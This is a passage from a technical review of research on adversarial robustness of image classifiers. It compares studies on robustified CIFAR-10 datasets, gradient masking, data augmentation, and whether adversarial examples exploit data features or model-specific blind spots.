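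The last figure is especially informative because Square Attack uses no gradients and usually does worse than gradient attacks on genuinely robust models. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's survey, for example, it left 58.12% of images correctly classified, while APGD-CE left 51.72%. Here Square Attack's random search lowered accuracy by 60 points more than APGD-CE did. Following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss failed to reach adversarial examples that were easy to find without it.

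APGD-CE alone reduced ResNet20's accuracy to 0.19%, so at this budget the model showed almost no robustness even against this single attack.

### How the networks became overconfident

Tsilivis and colleagues tracked the simple CNN's loss and gradient during training, separating the test images it classified correctly from those it got wrong. Both quantities shrank towards zero on the correctly classified images, while on the others the loss rose and the gradient grew very large. By the end, the network was extremely confident on nearly all test images, including many it misclassified. With adversarial training, the loss instead fell on both groups together, and the resulting network was, if anything, less confident than its accuracy justified.

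They interpret this as a network that sacrifices the images it can't classify to fit the rest in a "pseudo robust way". A simpler explanation also fits their curves. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further just by making its scores larger. Larger scores increase its confidence in right answers and the loss on wrong ones, which would produce both trends without any change in what the network has learned about images.

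The timing supports this reading. On the adv-KIP data, the simple CNN's clean accuracy rose quickly, but its accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes, when the training loss had already reached zero. Tsilivis and colleagues describe the curves for D_R as remarkably similar. Real robustness could also appear late in training, but tests with AutoAttack showed none.

Their training procedure probably made the problem worse. They trained the simple CNN, AlexNet and VGG11 for up to 2,000 passes, and chose the learning rate that gave the best robust accuracy under gradient attacks. High accuracy under these attacks can come from masked gradients as well as from real robustness, so this selection will tend to favor the networks whose gradients are most masked.

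The same diagnosis probably doesn't apply to most of the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner loss, which contains no probabilities, so its gradient doesn't fade as p_y approaches 1. If overconfidence had kept PGD on cross-entropy from finding many adversarial examples, an attack using this loss should have found them, but it did no better.

Yet Tsilivis and colleagues also found much less robustness than the 2019 paper reported at the same budgets. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 64/255 (about 0.25), VGG11 trained on the released images had 26.33% accuracy, and the other three networks had between 7% and 11%. At 128/255 (about 0.5), VGG11 had 6.94% and the others had less than 1%. The 2019 figures were 48.20% and 21.85%. The training images were the same, so the difference must come from the attack, the architecture or the training.

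### The effect of augmentation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that training without augmentation is not the standard setting. Ilyas and colleagues had trained M_R this way after a search over training settings. To see how much augmentation mattered, Li and colleagues built their own D_R from an ℓ2-robust source model and trained networks on it, varying only the augmentation. Each network was a ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs. The augmentations drew on random mirror flips, random crops that shift the image by up to four pixels, and jitter that alters its colours.

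| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour jitter | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Flips and crops together more than doubled robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 and nearly tripled it at ℓ∞ 4/255, while clean accuracy rose by only four points. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from crops. Adding flips to crops changed robust accuracy by less than a point, in opposite directions for the two norms, so that difference may be noise.

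Since all these figures come from AutoAttack, the gain can't come from the kind of gradient masking that inflated PGD accuracy in the earlier study. It looks like real robustness, or at least robustness that no component of AutoAttack could break. The network trained with flips and crops also had little gradient masking to begin with. At ℓ∞ 4/255, its accuracy was 14.35% under PGD with 1,000 steps and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a difference of two points. For the simple CNN at 8/255, the difference had been 53 points.

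This doesn't establish that augmentation prevents masking, because Li and colleagues also used a different architecture and trained for 50 passes instead of 2,000. The shorter training left much less time for the network's scores to grow after it had fitted the data. The comparison does show that training on D_R doesn't always cause severe gradient masking.

Li and colleagues leave open why augmentation helps so much. One possibility is that it works like extra data. In the artificial task in the first section, chance correlations in a small training set destroyed a learner's robustness while barely affecting its clean accuracy. A network that sees the same 50,000 images in the same positions on every pass has more opportunity to exploit such correlations. Random shifts would disrupt those that depend on exact pixel positions. This would explain why augmentation has a small effect on clean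 accuracy and a large one on robust accuracy in the table, but nobody has tested it directly in this setting.

Augmentation without D_R does not make a model robust. When Crawford and colleagues trained M on the original CIFAR-10 images with flips, crops, small rotations and colour jitter, it was only 3.7% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks of size 3/255. Augmentation seems to help a network retain more of the robustness that D_R provides.

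Li and colleagues conclude that robustified datasets give limited robustness even in ordinary supervised training, and even less with the self-supervised methods they mainly study. They don't present their results as a defense of the 2019 claim.

### The 2026 replication

Crawford and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with an ℓ∞ budget. Every CIFAR-10 model was a ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs with the same augmentation. They trained M_adv against seven-step PGD at 8/255.

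They tested all three models with 100 steps of targeted PGD, which tries to make the model give one particular wrong answer.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ 3/255 | ℓ∞ 5/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| M_adv | 87.8% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| M_R | 84.5% | 42.2% | 9.3% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

On clean images, M_R is about three points less accurate than M_adv. At 3/255, its robustness gain over M is about half that of M_adv, as it was in 2019 at ℓ2 0.25. The fraction drops to about a ninth at 5/255 and almost zero at 8/255. The robustness gap between M_R and M_adv grows from 41 points to nearly 70, then narrows to 60 only because M_adv also begins to fail at 8/255.

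Another way to compare the models is by the perturbation size that reduces their accuracy to 42%. For M, this size is about 1.8/255, estimated by drawing a straight line between its accuracies of 66.5% at 1/255 and 3.7% at 3/255. It is 3/255 for M_R and, by the same rough method, about 11/255 for M_adv. Training on D_R therefore lets a model withstand perturbations less than twice as large as M can, while adversarial training multiplies the size by about six. This helps explain why M_R can look impressive at 3/255, which is between the sizes at which M and M_R fail, and worthless at 8/255, which is beyond both.

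Crawford and colleagues found a similar pattern with a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. M_R kept 66.3% accuracy at 3/255, 37.5% at 5/255 and 12.7% at 8/255. M kept 47.7%, 17.5% and 4.0% at the same budgets, and M_adv kept 82.1% at 5/255 and 63.2% at 8/255. At 8/255, M_R keeps more accuracy than it does on CIFAR-10, but M is also more robust on this dataset, and M_R is still about 50 points behind M_adv.

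Their choice of attack has one advantage over the PGD that misled Tsilivis and colleagues. A targeted attack tries to reduce the loss for a chosen wrong class t. If the model is almost certain of the right class y, the gradient of that loss is approximately

∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_t

Neither term has a coefficient close to zero, so the attack can lower the correct class's score and raise the target class's score no matter how confident the model is.

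The disadvantage is that the attacker commits to one wrong answer when another might be easier to reach, which probably inflates the figure for M_adv. Croce and Hein tested a comparable network, trained for ℓ∞ 8/255, whose accuracy fell from 87.03% on clean images to 49.25% under AutoAttack. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in their survey, trained with additional data, kept only 59.53% at that budget. A plain ResNet-50 with 61.6% under AutoAttack would have beaten it. If the true figure for M_adv is nearer 50%, the robustness gap at 8/255 is closer to 50 points than to 60, which is still most of M_adv's robustness.

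Something similar may explain the small accuracies that remain at large budgets. M stays at 0.7% from 5/255 to 16/255, and M_R falls only from 2.0% at 8/255 to 1.7% at 16/255. Accuracy would level off like this if the attack failed on a few images for reasons unrelated to the budget. AutoAttack would probably succeed on most of those images.

### Comparing the measurements

The following table collects the main results for M_R on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the norm used to adversarially train the source model of D_R. The rows from Tsilivis and colleagues cover VGG11, the best of their four networks on the released images, and the simple CNN, which shows the most severe masking.

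| Study | Source norm | Network | Augmentation | Test budget | Attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues | ℓ2 | ResNet-50 | Yes | ℓ2 0.25 | PGD | 48.20% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | ℓ2 | VGG11 | None | ℓ2 0.25 | AutoAttack | 26.33% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | ℓ2 | ResNet-50 | Yes | ℓ2 0.5 | PGD | 21.85% |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 | ResNet-18 | Flips, crops | ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack | 19.49% |
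| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 | ResNet-18 | None | ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack | 8.24% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | ℓ2 | VGG11 | None | ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack | 6.94% |
| Crawford and colleagues | ℓ∞ | ResNet-50 | Flips, crops, rotations, jitter | ℓ∞ 3/255 | Targeted PGD | 42.2% |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 | ResNet-18 | Flips, crops | ℓ∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack | 12.37% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | ℓ2 | VGG11 | None | ℓ∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack | 4.65% |
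| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 | ResNet-18 | None | ℓ∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack | 4.27% |
| Crawford and colleagues | ℓ∞ | ResNet-50 | Flips, crops, rotations, jitter | ℓ∞ 5/255 | Targeted PGD | 9.3% |
| Crawford and colleagues | ℓ∞ | ResNet-50 | Flips, crops, rotations, jitter | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Targeted PGD | 2.0% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | ℓ∞ | Simple CNN | None | ℓ∞ 8/255 | PGD | 52.91% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | ℓ∞ | Simple CNN | None | ℓ∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.00% |

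The studies' results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Without augmentation, VGG11 and ResNet-18 give nearly the same results under AutoAttack at both ℓ2 0.5 and ℓ∞ 4/255, even though different groups trained them on different versions of D_R. With augmentation, the 19.49% that Li and colleagues measured under AutoAttack is close to the 21.85% reported in 2019. They used a smaller network and built their own dataset, so this isn't a direct retest of the original model. But if most of the 2019 figure had been an artefact of weak attacks, a similar model should have scored far lower under AutoAttack.

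Robustness also depends on architecture. Tsilivis and colleagues trained four networks on the same images without augmentation. Under ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, VGG11 kept 6.94% accuracy, while the other three kept less than 1%. These figures suggest that some networks gain much less robustness from D_R than others, although the best settings for one network may be poor for another.

Stronger attacks hardly change the robustness gap at ℓ2 0.5. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an ℓ2-trained network released in 2019 by Logan Engstrom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Ilyas, and others. Its clean accuracy of 90.83% matches the figure for M_adv in that paper, so it may be the same network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.24%, compared with the 70.90% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. This is about 50 points above the 19.49% reported by Li and colleagues, compared with a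 gap of 49 points in the original results.

The ℓ∞ results are harder to reconcile. Linear interpolation between Crawford and colleagues' figures at 3/255 and 5/255 gives their M_R an accuracy of about 26% at 4/255, roughly twice what Li and colleagues found. The actual value may be lower, because accuracy falls steeply at first and then flattens. An attack on a single target class is also weaker than AutoAttack, which tries nine, and a source model trained in the ℓ∞ norm may produce images that protect better against ℓ∞ attacks. The two groups' experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each of these factors contributes.

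The PGD figures in the table are upper bounds, since a better attack could only lower them. This barely matters for the 2.0% at 8/255, but it matters more for the 42.2% at 3/255, the highest figure without an AutoAttack result at a similar budget to check it. There is still reason to think that much of the 42.2% is real robustness. If misleading gradients were protecting those images, a larger budget would help the attack little, since PGD would start from the same image with the same useless gradient. Instead, the same attack on the same network cut accuracy to 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. For most of the images that survive at 3/255, PGD evidently has a useful gradient but too small a budget to reach a wrong answer.

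## Features of the data and blind spots of a single model

Robust accuracy measures how often attacks fail, but not what successful attacks exploit. A perturbation that makes a network mistake a cat for a deer may add a faint pattern that distinguishes deer from cats in photographs. Or it may exploit a blind spot of that network, an input it gets wrong but another network trained the same way would get right. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, the two cases call for different remedies. Better models with less overfitting might be enough if adversarial examples only exploited blind spots, but if they exploit useful patterns, better models will keep learning those patterns unless something discourages it.

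### Training on relabelled adversarial images

The companion experiment that Wallace criticised was the first test of this. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image to make a standard ResNet-50 predict a target class, using 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and then relabelled each image with that class. For example, a cat image that the ResNet-50 classifies as a deer after the attack is labelled "deer" in the new training set, although a person still sees a cat.

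If the perturbations only exploited blind spots of the ResNet-50, a new network trained on these images would learn something unrelated to deer in real photographs and do no better than guessing on the ordinary test set.

Ilyas and colleagues built two datasets by choosing the targets in two ways. In D_rand the target is random, so before the attack nothing in the image predicts its new label. In D_det the target is always the next class in the list, so cats are relabeled as deer, deer as dogs and dogs as frogs. The visible content of a D_det image does predict its new label, but a network that learns to call everything cat-shaped a deer will fit the training set and then misclassify every real cat.

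Networks trained on D_rand reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set, and networks trained on D_det reached 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the D_det network against shifted test labels, which label a cat as "deer". Its predictions matched only 16.2% of these labels, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content.

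The result depends on attacking a non-robust model. When Ilyas and colleagues built the two datasets with an adversarially trained network, test accuracy fell to 25.2% for D_rand and 5.8% for D_det, and the network trained on D_det matched 65.5% of the shifted labels. A perturbation of 0.5 seldom changes a robust network's prediction, so it adds little evidence for the target class. A network trained on the perturbed images therefore learns from their visible content instead.

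The effect also has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses a one-hidden-layer network trained on mutually orthogonal samples and finds that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for a new network to generalise.

### Leaked robust features

The D_rand figure has a weakness, because some of the accuracy may come from robust features that the attack nudged slightly towards the target. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

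The reply by Ilyas and colleagues gives an example in which a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.1. When the new labels are random, the average product of feature and label (counting "cat" as 1 and "dog" as −1) starts at 0. The attack raises the feature by 0.1 on every image with the new label "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on every image with the new label "dog", so the average rises to 0.1. A learner can pick up this small correlation and then classify real cats and dogs easily, since their values differ by 2. This can't happen in D_det, because a dog with the new label "cat" moves from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

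Goh trained a linear classifier on only the ten linear features of a robust linear model, whose robustness at ℓ2 0.25 can be verified analytically. The classifier reached 23.5% test accuracy when trained on D_rand and 6.81% when trained on D_det, while guessing would give 10%. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests. The estimate is also a lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might recover more. The D_rand built with a robust network gave 25.2%, which is close to Goh's figure and may well reflect the same leakage.

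Ilyas and colleagues accept the finding and say that this concern was a main reason for building D_det. Goh agrees that D_det provides stronger evidence. The case for useful non-robust features therefore depends mainly on the 43.7% result from D_det.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples of the other sort. The method attacks a ResNet-18, f, while protecting ten other ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different random starting weights. For an image with true class y and target class t, it looks for a permitted image x′ that minimises

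L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, y)

The first term makes f predict t, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting y. The resulting examples also fail to fool new networks that weren't used to construct them. Nakkiran then repeated the D_det experiment with these examples.

| Attack on f | Fools f | Fools a new network | Trained on the relabelled images: true test labels | Trained on the relabelled images: shifted test labels |
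| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

At these perturbation budgets (the ℓ2 budget is five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used), almost every image has blind spots within reach. Ordinary PGD usually doesn't end up in them, perhaps because nothing steers it away from useful features.

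Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also think Nakkiran's result supports a link between transfer and features. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on D_det and found that the better an architecture learned from it, the more often the original adversarial examples fooled standard networks of that architecture. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and training on them doesn't help a network classify ordinary images.

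Engstrom and colleagues also argue in the reply, less convincingly, that if PGD leaked only a little non-robust signal, networks trained on D_det would still rely mainly on the visible content, and theirs did not. But in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, the new network did rely mainly on the visible content, matching 40.4% of the shifted labels and 23.7% of the true ones. How strongly a network prefers the perturbations evidently depends on the setup. An accuracy of 23.7% on the true labels is still far above what the network could have learned from the visible content, so the non-robust signal is present in both cases.

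Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions of the experiment in 2026. With ordinary attacks, training on D_rand gave 62.0% test accuracy and training on D_det gave 33.4%. With Nakkiran's loss, the figures were 11.3% and 7.8%. The 11.3% is easier to interpret because the visible content of D_rand is unrelated to the labels, and a network that learns nothing should score about 10%. The visible content of D_det lowers accuracy, so a score below 10% doesn't show whether the perturbations taught the network anything.

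Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that exploits a blind spot in one set of weights without adding or removing a predictive feature of the data.

Bugs can occur even when the data has no non-robust features. Nakkiran's "adversarial squares" are images that are entirely black or white (pixel values of −1 or 1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses overall brightness withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Yet when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image.

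The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels. A network that classifies one white image as "black" and its near-identical neighbours as "white" must change its answer over a tiny distance, based only on the noise. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) also reports that fitting wrong labels raises test error, and raises error under attack even more.

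### Measuring the use of data features

Nakkiran's adversarial examples were designed to be bugs. Crawford and colleagues devised a score, JS_Δ, to classify the adversarial examples that ordinary attacks find, including those against M_R. The score quantifies the transfer test from the first section. Copies of a network that differ only in their random starting weights often learn very similar decision boundaries, which suggests that they use the same features.

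For each network they attack, Crawford and colleagues train four more with the same architecture, data and procedure but different random seeds. They compute the score as follows.

1. Run the original image through the four networks and average their class probabilities. Call the result P. Do the same for the adversarial image and call the result Q.
2. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between P and Q. By the usual definition, with R = (P + Q)/2 as the midpoint, this is

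 JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/rᵢ) )

 where the sums run over the classes. The distance is zero if P and Q are identical and largest if they share no probability.
3. Divide by the average distance between two unmodified images, one from the original image's class and one from the adversarial class.

The division is necessary because a more confident ensemble produces larger distances between any two classes, which would make raw distances hard to compare across models. Dividing also removes the dependence on the base of the logarithm.

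A score near 1 means the attack changed the ensemble's output about as much as replacing the cat with a real deer would. A score near 0 means the ensemble's output hardly changed, so the attack probably exploited a blind spot in the attacked network.

A small example with two classes gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the ensemble gives every unmodified cat a probability of 98% for "cat", and every unmodified deer a probability of 98% for "deer". With logarithms to base 2, the distance between a cat and a deer is 0.927. An attack then makes the target network call a cat a deer. If the ensemble's probability for "cat" falls to 10%, the distance between the two outputs is 0.831, and JS_Δ is 0.831/0.927, or about 0.90. Other outcomes give these scores:

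| Ensemble's probability for "cat" after the attack | JS_Δ |
| --- | --- |
| 97.7% | 0.01 |
| 96% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.16 |
| 74% (one of the four networks fooled) | 0.34 |
| 50% (two fooled) | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 2% (all four fooled) | 1.00 |

Crawford and colleagues report the share of successful adversarial examples that score below the strict cut-offs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. In this example, an attack has not transferred in any ordinary sense if the ensemble still assigns "cat" a probability of 90%, yet its score of 0.16 is above all three cut-offs. The shares therefore probably undercount the examples that fail to transfer, and a score above 0.10 is weak evidence that an attack worked mainly through data features.

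### Checking the score

Crawford and colleagues validate JS_Δ by comparing ordinary adversarial examples with examples made by Nakkiran's method, which lowers the score. The relabelling results above are half of this comparison. In those results, a new network learns about real photographs from the ordinary examples but not from Nakkiran's, which don't transfer.

The other half uses data augmentation, which encourages a network to rely on features that survive random changes to the image. An adversarial example that works through those features should survive the same changes. Crawford and colleagues attacked test images at ℓ∞ 16/255, applied the training augmentations to the results, and ran the attacked network on them again. The network still classified 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples as the target class. It classified only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones as the target class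 and 85.7% as their original class.

This is good evidence that the two groups work differently, and the augmentation test is useful because it needs only the attacked network. But the comparison is between extremes, since nearly all ordinary examples can be expected to score high at such a large budget, and the others come from a loss designed to make them score low. It doesn't establish that an example scoring 0.3 uses features less than one scoring 0.6. It also doesn't test the low-scoring examples that ordinary attacks find at small budgets, which are the ones people need the score to identify in practice.

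### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The distinction already matters in one dispute. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that perturbs a model's weights instead of its inputs:

min over w of E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(w + v, x, y) ]

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to improve clean accuracy, favours weights around which the loss stays low. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that it also gives some robustness. At a small ℓ2 budget of 32/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 3.4% with ordinary training to 25.4% with SAM, while clean accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm reached 57.5% under the same attack but only 64.2% on clean images.

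Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to SAM making a network rely more on robust features. Their intuition is that SAM and adversarial training both change the same product. If a layer computes Wx, changing the input adds Wδ and changing the weights adds δx, so a network that tolerates one change may tolerate the other.

They also prove a result for an artificial task like the one in the first section, with one robust coordinate and many weak ones. They measure the ratio of the weight on the robust coordinate to the total weight on the others. With that section's numbers, standard training gives a ratio of about 0.055. By their formulas, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 doubles it, while SAM with a weight perturbation of 0.1 raises it by less than 1%. The theorem gets the direction of the effect right, but such a small increase does little to explain a jump from 3.4% to 25.4%.

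Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation, that SAM removes bugs and leaves the features unchanged. They plotted the target-class loss around individual adversarial images. It had a sharp, narrow minimum around low-scoring examples, but around high-scoring ones it was about as smooth as around natural images. They then trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with SAM and attacked it. At 1/255, 27.8% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.10, compared with 64.3% for standard training. On SVHN at 3/255, SAM reduced the share from 34.7% to 0.2%.

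A rough calculation suggests that the share of bugs fell because there were fewer bugs, not because there were more feature-based successes. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 66.5% with standard training and 79.1% with SAM. If both models classify about 94% of clean images correctly, low-scoring attacks succeeded on roughly 18% of test images with standard training and 4% with SAM, while other attacks succeeded on about 10% and 11%.

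By the same calculation, at 3/255 low-scoring attacks fall from about 36% to 14% and the rest rise from 55% to 73%. The attacker has enough budget to use features where bugs are no longer available, and robust accuracy rises only from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation must be to change the features a model uses. Their adapted attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation, using gradients from the four-network ensemble and checking for success on the separate target network. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 size was 0.38 with standard training, 0.38 with SAM and 1.61 with adversarial training. On SVHN, the averages were 0.65, 0.59 and 1.03, in the same order. If SAM had taught these models more robust features, it should have required larger perturbations than standard training. This measurement avoids the problem with thresholds, but it still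 depends on the ensemble.

Theoretical work supports this. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) proves that flatness of the loss gives local but not global robustness, and describes flat regions where a model is confidently wrong. Removing sharp spots would not remove these regions.

### Blind spots that several models share

The main difficulty with JS_Δ is that its four networks share the training images, architecture and training procedure of the network under attack. If those choices produce the same blind spot in all five networks, the attack will transfer, and JS_Δ will count a bug as a data feature.

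Models that differ only in their starting weights seem to share more weaknesses than more varied models do. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, trained groups of classifiers on handwritten digits and counted how many different perturbations of an image it took to fool a given share of each group. It took fewer to fool groups that varied only in starting weights than groups that also varied in training data, procedure and architecture. The more varied groups were also more accurate, and some of their members may have been harder to fool individually, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of shared weaknesses.

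Wrong labels are one possible source of shared blind spots, because five networks that fit the same mislabelled images may become fragile in the same places. The adversarial squares would be a good test because they contain no non-robust features, so any high score on them would be a false positive.

An older explanation of transfer doesn't involve non-robust features of the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed both adversarial examples and their transfer across architectures and training sets to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks.

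The relabelling experiments partly answer this objection. If all five networks shared a blind spot unrelated to real deer, examples that exploited it would fool all five, but a new network trained on those examples would learn nothing about real deer. New networks do learn about the real classes from ordinary adversarial examples, so many of those examples must carry information about the classes. However, this result applies to a training set as a whole and doesn't show whether a particular high-scoring example uses a feature or a shared blind spot.

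Li and colleagues question what the relabelling experiments measure, since the new networks learn from labels as the old ones did. They trained networks on a non-robust dataset with three methods that don't use labels, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representations. With contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, accuracy was 43% of what the same method achieved on the original CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79% for a robustified dataset. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained by contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

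That conclusion goes further than the definition of a useful feature, which requires only correlation with the label. A method trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. But the transfer results matter for JS_Δ, because an ensemble that included networks trained by contrastive learning would probably give many of the same adversarial examples lower scores.

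The score can also err in the other direction. If the attacked network learned a predictive pattern that the other four missed, an attack on that pattern would look like a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail for architectures and datasets where performance varies a lot between training runs.

They also expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum, and note that even Nakkiran's method may let some non-robust features through. Small budgets make such mixtures likely. Suppose an image lies unusually close to the attacked network's decision boundary but not to those of the other four. A slight change to a feature that all five use can then flip the attacked network's answer while barely changing the ensemble's. The attack used a real feature of the data, but it succeeded because of where one network's boundary lies, so JS_Δ will be low.

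## Evidence that non-robust features return

At ℓ∞ 8/255, M_R is about 60 points less robust than M_adv. The distinction between bugs and features suggests two explanations. M_R may have learned robust features from D_R and lack only the protection against adversarial bugs that adversarial training also provides. Or M_R may rely on non-robust features again, even though D_R was meant to make them useless.

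If the bug explanation is right, much of the 2019 argument would still hold. Rewriting the dataset would have worked, and another method, such as SAM, might fix the bugs. This would also fit Li and colleagues' conclusion that robust features alone are insufficient and that real robustness requires dealing with weaknesses in both data and models. They had trained networks on a robustified dataset with four learning methods, and the least robust kept 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255.

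Crawford and colleagues tested the bug explanation with JS_Δ, which compares the average output of four sibling networks before and after an attack. If M_R's vulnerability comes from bugs, most attacks that fool it should barely change its siblings' outputs, so JS_Δ should be near 0. If it comes from non-robust features, the siblings' outputs should change too, because the siblings rely on the same features.

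### Scores for the three models

At 8/255, 9.6% of the successful attacks on M_R scored below 0.10, compared with 0.2% for M and 36.6% for M_adv. The other 90.4% of successful attacks on M_R noticeably changed the siblings' output. Crawford and colleagues conclude that most of the successful attacks on M_R manipulate features of the data, and that M_R's features are less robust than M_adv's.

These shares count only successful attacks, and few attacks on M_adv succeed at this budget, so M_adv can have the highest share of bugs without being the model most prone to them. The last two columns of the following table give rough percentages of all test images, calculated by multiplying each share by the difference between clean and robust accuracy.

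| Model | Budget (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | Test images lost to attacks below 0.10 | Test images lost to attacks above 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 18% | 10% |
| M | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 36% | 55% |
| M | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 14% | 80% |
| M | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 93% |
| M_R | 3/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% | 17% | 25% |
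| M_R | 5/255 | 9.3% | 30.9% | 23% | 52% |
| M_R | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 8% | 75% |
| M_adv | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% | 4% | 5% |
| M_adv | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% | 10% | 17% |
| M_adv | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% | 18% | 56% |
| M_adv | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 3% | 83% |

At 8/255, low-scoring attacks succeed against M_R on about 8% of test images and against M_adv on about 10%. Higher-scoring attacks succeed against M_R on about 75% and against M_adv on about 17%. Almost all of the robustness gap at this budget therefore comes from attacks that also affect the sibling networks. This supports Crawford and colleagues' conclusion better than the raw shares do.

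The bug explanation does better at 5/255. Low-scoring attacks succeed against M_R on 23% of test images and against M_adv on only 4%, which accounts for 19 points of the nearly 70-point gap between them. Higher-scoring attacks account for another 47 points, and the rest comes from a difference in clean accuracy. A cut-off of 0.10 is strict, so the true contribution of bugs may be larger. M_R seems to have less protection against bugs than M_adv, but this accounts for the smaller part of the gap.

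Bugs within reach at 5/255 are still within reach at 8/255, so the drop in M_R's share of bugs from 23% to 8% doesn't mean the model has become safer from them. PGD finds other perturbations first. Crawford and colleagues expect gradient attacks to favour features of the data, because predictive features influence the loss most during training. They also find that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, which would explain why the share of bugs falls in all three models as the budget grows.

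JS_Δ can't measure how many bugs remain within the perturbation budget, because it scores only the adversarial example that the attack returns. A more direct test would be to attack both M_R and M_adv with the loss that Nakkiran designed to find non-transferring examples, and compare the success rates at each budget. Crawford and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### The budget at which features give way

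Most of the difference between the models' shares of low-scoring attacks disappears when the models are compared at similar robust accuracy. M_R at 5/255, M_adv at 16/255 and M at 3/255 all have robust accuracies between 3% and 15%, and their shares are 30.9%, 24.5% and 39.6%, which puts M_R between the other two. The share seems to depend mostly on how far the attack budget exceeds what the model can withstand.

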